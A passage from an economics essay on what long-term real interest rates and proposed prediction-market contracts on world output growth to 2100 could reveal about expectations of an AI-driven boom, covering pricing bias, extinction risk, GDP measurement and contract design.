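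New 10-year TIPS yielded 2.50% on 30 July. Combined with the 30-year yield from mid-July, this implies a real rate of about 3.3% a year from 2036 to 2056. The equivalent rate in June 2025 was about 2.9%, based on yields listed by Enna (2025) in *Let's take the long view on real yields*. With time preference of 1% and no uncertainty, the interest-rate rule converts the 3.3% rate to yearly growth of 2.3% if σ is 1, 1.2% if σ is 2, or 4.4% if σ is 0.53, the average in Chow and colleagues' regressions. Part of the 3.3% may be a reward for the risk of holding long bonds, which would make all three growth figures too high.

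The recent rise has simpler explanations. Tipswatch attributes most of the increase in 2026 to that year's inflation shock. But investors don't seem to expect high inflation to last for decades. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) put the ordinary 30-year yield at 5.17% when the real yield was nearly 3%, which implies average inflation of a little over 2%. The shock may instead have raised real yields by making investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates high.

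The boom of the late 1990s is a rough comparison. American productivity grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%, according to Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026). Klein thinks real rates are now lower than they would be if a similar boom were coming. The 30-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, about 1.4 points above the August 2026 auction, although few of these bonds existed and their yields were erratic. Even the highest yields of 2026 were below those of a boom far smaller than the ones AI companies' leaders predict.

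Spending by technology companies suggests much higher expectations. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses these companies' AI investment and industry forecasts to estimate the growth they must be expecting. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the estimate is high GDP growth with a lot of uncertainty. In an interview recorded in March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not yet appeared in interest rates. One possible reason is that the people ordering data centres are mostly not the people buying government bonds, and the two groups have different beliefs about AI. Another is that the uncertainty makes safe bonds more attractive, which would hold yields down even if both groups expected the same growth.

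## What average growth to 2100 can reveal about AI

Suppose an exchange listed a contract that pays $1 if gross world product grows by more than 5% a year on average from 2026 to 2100. Output in 2100 would have to be more than 37 times its 2026 level. Hardly anyone would trade it if their money earned nothing for 74 years, so suppose also that positions earn full interest and the market is active. Even then, the price would not show when a boom was likely to come or whether AI would cause it.

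### Timing and causes

If output grows 30% a year for ten years and 2% a year for the other 64, it multiplies by 49, an average of 5.4% a year. The average is the same whether the boom begins in 2030 or 2085, and some paths with no explosive growth also reach it.

| Growth path | Output in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Output in 2060 | Output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year from 2030 to 2040, otherwise 2% | 14.9 | 22 | 49 |
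| 30% a year from 2085 to 2095, otherwise 2% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 49 |
| 2% until 2050, then 7.1% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 49 |
| 5.4% every year | 2.1 | 6.0 | 49 |

The contract pays $1 on all four paths, so its price would not help a government decide whether to prepare for a boom in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who make no claim about 2080 or 2100, could agree with their opponents on the contract's price and still disagree about everything before 2041.

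A low average is ambiguous too. One year of 30% growth among 73 years of 2% growth gives an average of 2.3%, and 30% annual growth that begins in 2097 and continues until 2100 gives 3.0%. Both meet the definition of explosive growth, but the contract would pay nothing in either case.

The average also combines different causes. An extra percentage point of population growth would roughly double the number of people by 2100 and add about a point to GWP growth. Faster catch-up by poor countries could add more. These explanations become less plausible as the threshold rises, and at 5% AI is the most likely one. Even then, the price combines the chance of advanced AI with the size of its effect:

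price = chance of AI × chance of 5% growth with AI + chance of no AI × chance of 5% growth without it

Suppose the chance of 5% growth without AI is 1%. A 30% chance of AI and a 40% chance that it brings such growth give a price of 12.7 cents, as do a 60% chance of AI and a 20.5% chance that it brings such growth. Someone with the first beliefs doubts that AI will arrive, while someone with the second doubts that it will do much for growth. A single price cannot separate these two kinds of doubt, as Karger and colleagues tried to do in their survey.

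### What additional contracts would recover

Contracts at several thresholds would show how large a boom traders thought possible. One decade of 30% growth brings the average to 5.4%, and two decades bring it to 8.9%, so a second contract at 8% would help to distinguish one boom decade from two.

Contracts with earlier deadlines would provide some information about the timing of growth. An exchange could list contracts on whether output will reach 20 times its 2026 level by 2040, 2060, 2080 and 2100. At 3% annual growth, output would reach that level in about 2127. If the contracts traded at 2, 9, 15 and 20 cents on the dollar, the prices would imply a 7% chance that output first reaches the target between 2040 and 2060. For the prices to be read this way, traders would need to earn full interest on all four contracts.

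A pair of contracts can separate the chance of advanced AI from its effect on growth. The first pays $1 if AI passes an agreed test of ability, and the second pays $1 only if AI passes the test and average growth exceeds 5%. Dividing the second price by the first gives the chance of growth above 5% if AI passes. With the beliefs in the example above, the prices would be 30 and 12 cents in one case, which gives 40%, and 60 and 12.3 cents in the other, which gives 20.5%. The test must not mention growth, or the answer would be partly true by definition.

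Even this ratio would not measure how much growth AI causes. For example, a long peace might make both AI progress and growth more likely, and some of the growth that the ratio associates with AI would then come from peace.

### Why an extra dollar is worth less in a boom

A growth contract pays out when most people are already rich, so they will pay less for it. Under logarithmic utility (σ = 1 in the interest-rate rule), an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much. A decade of 30% annual growth would allow roughly that increase in consumption.

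Let p be the chance of a boom that multiplies consumption by k. If a dollar in an ordinary world has a value of 1, a claim to $1 in the boom is worth p/k today. A sure claim, which pays $1 in either world, is worth p/k + (1 − p). The price of the boom claim relative to the sure one is therefore

(p/k) ÷ (p/k + 1 − p)

With a 20% chance of tenfold consumption, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%. The contract would therefore trade at 2.4 cents even if everyone in the market believed that the chance of a boom was 20%.

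*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the general formula, which multiplies each outcome's probability by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, then scales the products to add up to 1. Economists call the resulting numbers risk-neutral probabilities, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) interprets event contract prices as probabilities of this kind.

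The correction is easier to apply to odds, because the odds implied by the price are the true odds divided by k. If k is 10, true odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40. Someone who sees a price of 10 cents, or odds of 1 to 9, and expects a boom to raise consumption tenfold can multiply the odds by ten to get 10 to 9, a probability of 53%.

People can be unwilling to pay 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a boom, even if they believe a boom has a 20% chance of happening. At a price of 20 cents, a trader with $1 of wealth that would become $10 in a boom would like to sell nine contracts for $1.80. Without a boom, the trader would have $2.80. In a boom, the trader would have $11.80, pay out $9 and again be left with $2.80. Everyone would want to make this trade and nobody would take the other side, so the price would fall until people no longer wanted to sell, at 2.4 cents.

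The usual justification for reading prices as probabilities does not cover bets on an economic boom. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that if traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Their proof assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That is reasonable for a football match, but a boom would change almost everyone's wealth.

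The pair of contracts on AI and growth has the same bias. If AI has a 30% chance of arriving, and a tenfold boom has a 40% chance with AI and a 1% chance without it, dividing the two prices would put the chance of a boom given AI at about 6% instead of 40%. Locking up traders' money pushes prices the other way, by making contracts on unlikely events too expensive, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

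### How the result depends on its assumptions

The 2.4% figure assumes that traders agree on the probability, that a boom enriches them all equally, and that they bet only a small part of their wealth. The table varies one or two assumptions at a time, including the value of σ, which measures aversion to uneven consumption.

| Assumptions about the boom and the traders | Price if the chance is 20% |
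|---|---|
| Consumption rises tenfold, σ = 1 | 2.4% |
| Consumption doubles, σ = 1 | 11% |
| Consumption rises a hundredfold, σ = 1 | 0.25% |
| Consumption rises tenfold, σ = 0.5 | 7.3% |
| Consumption rises tenfold, σ = 2 | 0.25% |
| Traders' consumption falls by a quarter, σ = 1 | 25% |
| Traders' consumption falls by a quarter, σ = 4 | 44% |

The last two rows use an example from *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to the specifications of an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the example, AI raises total consumption by 50%, but the typical investor's share halves, leaving that investor 25% poorer. Money is then worth more to the investor in a boom, so the contract acts as insurance. In the paper's model, a 1% yearly chance of such an event makes AI shares about twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Chen warns that one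 result is wrong as stated, but it concerns whether investors would want to block AI, not how they price shares.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on who trades. People who expect AI to take their wages would want to buy the contract, and people who own AI companies would want to sell it. Sellers would probably have more influence because they have more money, which would keep the price below the true probability. If the boom brought many new things to buy, the price would be somewhat higher, because extra money would remain useful to rich people.

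### Paying in shares

Some bettors have partly solved this problem by tying the stakes to share prices. Bryan Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett uses the same test for gross world product as Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders. If growth passes the test by 2043, Caplan pays Barnett whatever $2,000 of American shares bought in July 2023 is then worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. Caplan explained on Bet On It that $2,000 in cash would be "a trivial sum" if Barnett were right.

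If the shares become ten times as valuable in a boom while an extra dollar becomes worth a tenth as much, the two effects cancel. For a 20% chance, the price as a fraction of one share is

(0.2 × 10 × 1/10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 × 1/10 + 0.8) = 20%

*Pricing under the Benchmark Approach* (Platen, 2025) describes a general version of this result. It uses the portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate, which an investor with logarithmic utility would also choose. When prices and payouts are measured in units of that portfolio, the price of a claim is its expected payout under real-world probabilities. Because the ideal portfolio requires heavy borrowing and is hard to build, Platen uses a broad selection of shares as a substitute.

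The remedy works only if share values rise in line with traders' consumption. With a tenfold rise in consumption, a 20% chance would trade at 7% if shares rose threefold and at 43% if they rose thirtyfold. Share prices could lag if much of the wealth from AI went to founders and private investors, as Chen's model assumes.

### Worlds in which nobody can collect

AI could kill everyone before 2100. Less drastically, the exchange could close, money could lose its value, or governments could stop publishing GDP. Both sides of the contract would then be worthless, so traders have no reason to take these worlds into account when choosing between YES and NO. Leaving aside the lower value of money in a boom, the price is

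chance of a boom in which the contract pays ÷ chance that either side pays

The price has become a forecast conditional on the survival of both humanity and the exchange. Suppose there is a 60% chance of ordinary growth, 20% of a boom and 20% of extinction. The contract trades at 20 ÷ 80, or 25 cents. If there were no risk of extinction and the chance of ordinary growth were 80%, it would trade at 20 cents. Traders who became more afraid of extinction could therefore push up the price of a growth contract, and a newspaper might mistake the rise for optimism.

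The price could also fall for the same reason. If traders feared that half of the possible booms would end in extinction, the chances would be 80% for ordinary growth and 10% each for a boom and extinction. The price would then be 11 cents, and observers might conclude that traders now expected less from AI. Long-term real interest rates would help observers a little in avoiding this mistake because, as Chow and colleagues argued, both a boom and extinction should raise them.

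The risk that an exchange will close distorts the price only if closure is more likely in some worlds than in others. Suppose the exchange has an 80% chance of surviving ordinary growth but a 40% chance of surviving a boom, perhaps because a boom replaces most of today's institutions. A 20% chance of a boom then produces a price of 11 cents. If money would lose its value in a boom, that would also push the price towards zero.

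Changing the settlement rules can't solve the problem of extinction. RyanBeck's Metaculus question counts extinction as a result below its lowest value, which works for a forecast. A contract could copy that rule, but a trader who bet on extinction would not be alive to collect the payout.

Someone who bets on extinction has to be paid first. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which Colbourn's opponent gave €10,000 in advance to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring interest, the bet favours Colbourn only if the chance of extinction is above 50%. In a comment on the post, someone offering similar bets of up to $250,000 found it hard to guarantee repayment. A house might not be legally enforceable as collateral, and escrow would tie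 up the money. If a bet ran for the 74 years to 2100, the lender's grandchildren might have to collect from the borrower's grandchildren.

### When GDP and prosperity diverge

A contract can pay out correctly and still mislead people about how much AI has changed people's lives. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that people who learned how fast GDP would grow in two possible futures should often hope for the one with slower growth. He still accepts that GDP is a good guide when comparing countries today, or one country at different times.

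The argument starts from how statisticians calculate real growth. They take the growth in the quantity of each good and weight it by the share of spending on that good:

real growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output soon grows by a steady 1% a year. People are better off, since they have music and as much food as before. But each additional meal matters less to people who already have plenty to eat, so spending shifts towards music. Once music accounts for three-quarters of spending, real growth is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, and it eventually approaches 1%.

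A growth contract could settle the wrong way in such an economy. Without music, output grows 37-fold in 74 years. If growth instead falls to 1% after the first 20 years, output grows only about 4.5-fold, an average of 2.1% a year. A contract with a 3% threshold would pay out in the world without music but not in the better world that has it.

Real GDP also depends on the path an economy takes. If people gave up string quartets in 2100, they would have the same food as if quartets had never been invented, but measured real GDP would be lower. The contract could therefore settle differently in two worlds with identical goods in 2100.

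This problem arises because people change what they buy as they get richer, and it would remain even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity correctly. Perfect surveys of what people would pay to keep new goods would not solve it either, though Trammell agrees that they would solve the separate problem, already known to statisticians, of undervaluing new goods.

A stronger reply is that spending has long been shifting towards slowly growing goods without stopping growth. Trammell suspects that such shifts help explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady. AI would break the pattern if robots could make everything, including new goods and more robots, much faster than people can. He finds this argument powerful, and gives roughly even odds that real GDP growth will eventually peak at more than ten times its current rate. Still, he argues that slow GDP growth would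 not prove that AI had changed little.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), by contrast, the economist Diane Coyle describes growth as the satisfaction of human needs and wants, and complains that few studies of AI examine what the higher productivity will be for. On this view, AI must provide valuable new goods and services to produce much growth. Both economists could be right, because a new good can raise growth while its output is expanding quickly and lower it later.

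### Settlement with goods that don't exist yet

Most of what people buy in 2100 may not exist today, so statisticians won't be able to compare 2100 with today directly. They will instead link 74 comparisons between neighbouring years, which have most of their goods in common. Small errors in these comparisons compound along the chain.

AI already shows how much measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. The newsletter *Import AI 459* quotes an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Suppose statisticians accepted this growth rate, counted the whole sector in an American GDP of about $30 trillion, and found that falling prices kept its share of spending constant. Valuing output at the first year's prices would add about 22 percentage points to that year's growth, while using the second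 year's prices would add 0.8 points. American statisticians take a geometric average of the two methods, which would add about 11 points, nearly enough for MacAskill to win the 15% wager.

More ordinary accounting problems also matter. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. It thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error that large could decide a contract on a single year of American growth. It would matter less for a contract on world output if another country's statistics recorded the missing income.

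Fixing prices at their 2026 level would simplify the rules but produce stranger results. In Trammell's example, someone turns the oceans into orange juice. GDP at 2026 prices would soar, although people would have gained little except free orange juice. Fixed methods can also create legal problems, as with Argentina's GDP-linked securities, where the courts tied payments to 1993 methods until 2035.

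### A better set of contracts

No single contract could solve all these problems, and each improvement has a cost.

| Feature | What it would add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds for total output | The size of the boom | Fewer traders for each contract |
| Deadlines from 2035 to 2100 | When traders expect a boom | More contracts to run, with the latest ones still hard to trade |
| Largest one-year rise above an earlier peak | Booms too short to move the average | A single wrong figure could decide the outcome |
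| Paired contracts on an AI test | The chance of AI, separate from its effect on growth | Disputes over the test, and no proof of causation |
| Payment in shares of a world index fund | Less bias from money losing value in a boom | Someone must hold the fund for decades, and shares may not match consumption |
| Loans that people repay only if the world survives | Beliefs about extinction | A high risk of default |
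| Other measures alongside GDP | Changes that GDP misses | More data to collect, with errors of its own |
| A fixed statistical method and a named successor agency | Fewer legal disputes | An outdated method, or an agency with power over the result |

The wording of the thresholds could also affect prices. Moll and Imas expect people to give much lower forecasts if asked how much richer the world will be in 15 years than if asked for a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which may sound like a lot, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. The exchange should therefore display both the multiple and the growth rate, for example "37 times today's output, or 5% a year".

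Index funds would make long contracts more attractive, but maybe not attractive enough. Astral Codex Ten considers a trader who buys a contract that is 5% too cheap and holds it for 100 years. If shares grow by 5% a year, the trader ends up with 138 times the stake, compared with 131 times for someone who just held the fund. Shares that grow by 6% a year would give 339 times the stake. Skilled investors would have better uses for their time, so a sponsor would probably have to pay some of them to trade.

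Energy use is the easiest measure to add to GDP, and Barnett's earlier bet with Ted Sanders already includes it. For living standards, Trammell suggests combining interest rates with the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, on the reasoning that people will pay more to stay alive if their lives are better. This measure would capture benefits that GDP misses, but estimates of what people will pay for safety are probably too uncertain to settle a large bet. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* discusses a paper on this approach by Trammell and Chad Jones.

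A sponsor with a small budget should start with contracts on the largest one-year rise in world output by 2035 and by 2045, paid in fund shares and paired with a test of AI. Like Moll's wager, these contracts could pay out as soon as the rise occurred. Most traders could expect to be alive when they settled, and the results would come early enough to check other forecasts. A contract on average growth to 2100 would mainly add information about booms after 2045, which a forecasting question can provide much more cheaply.
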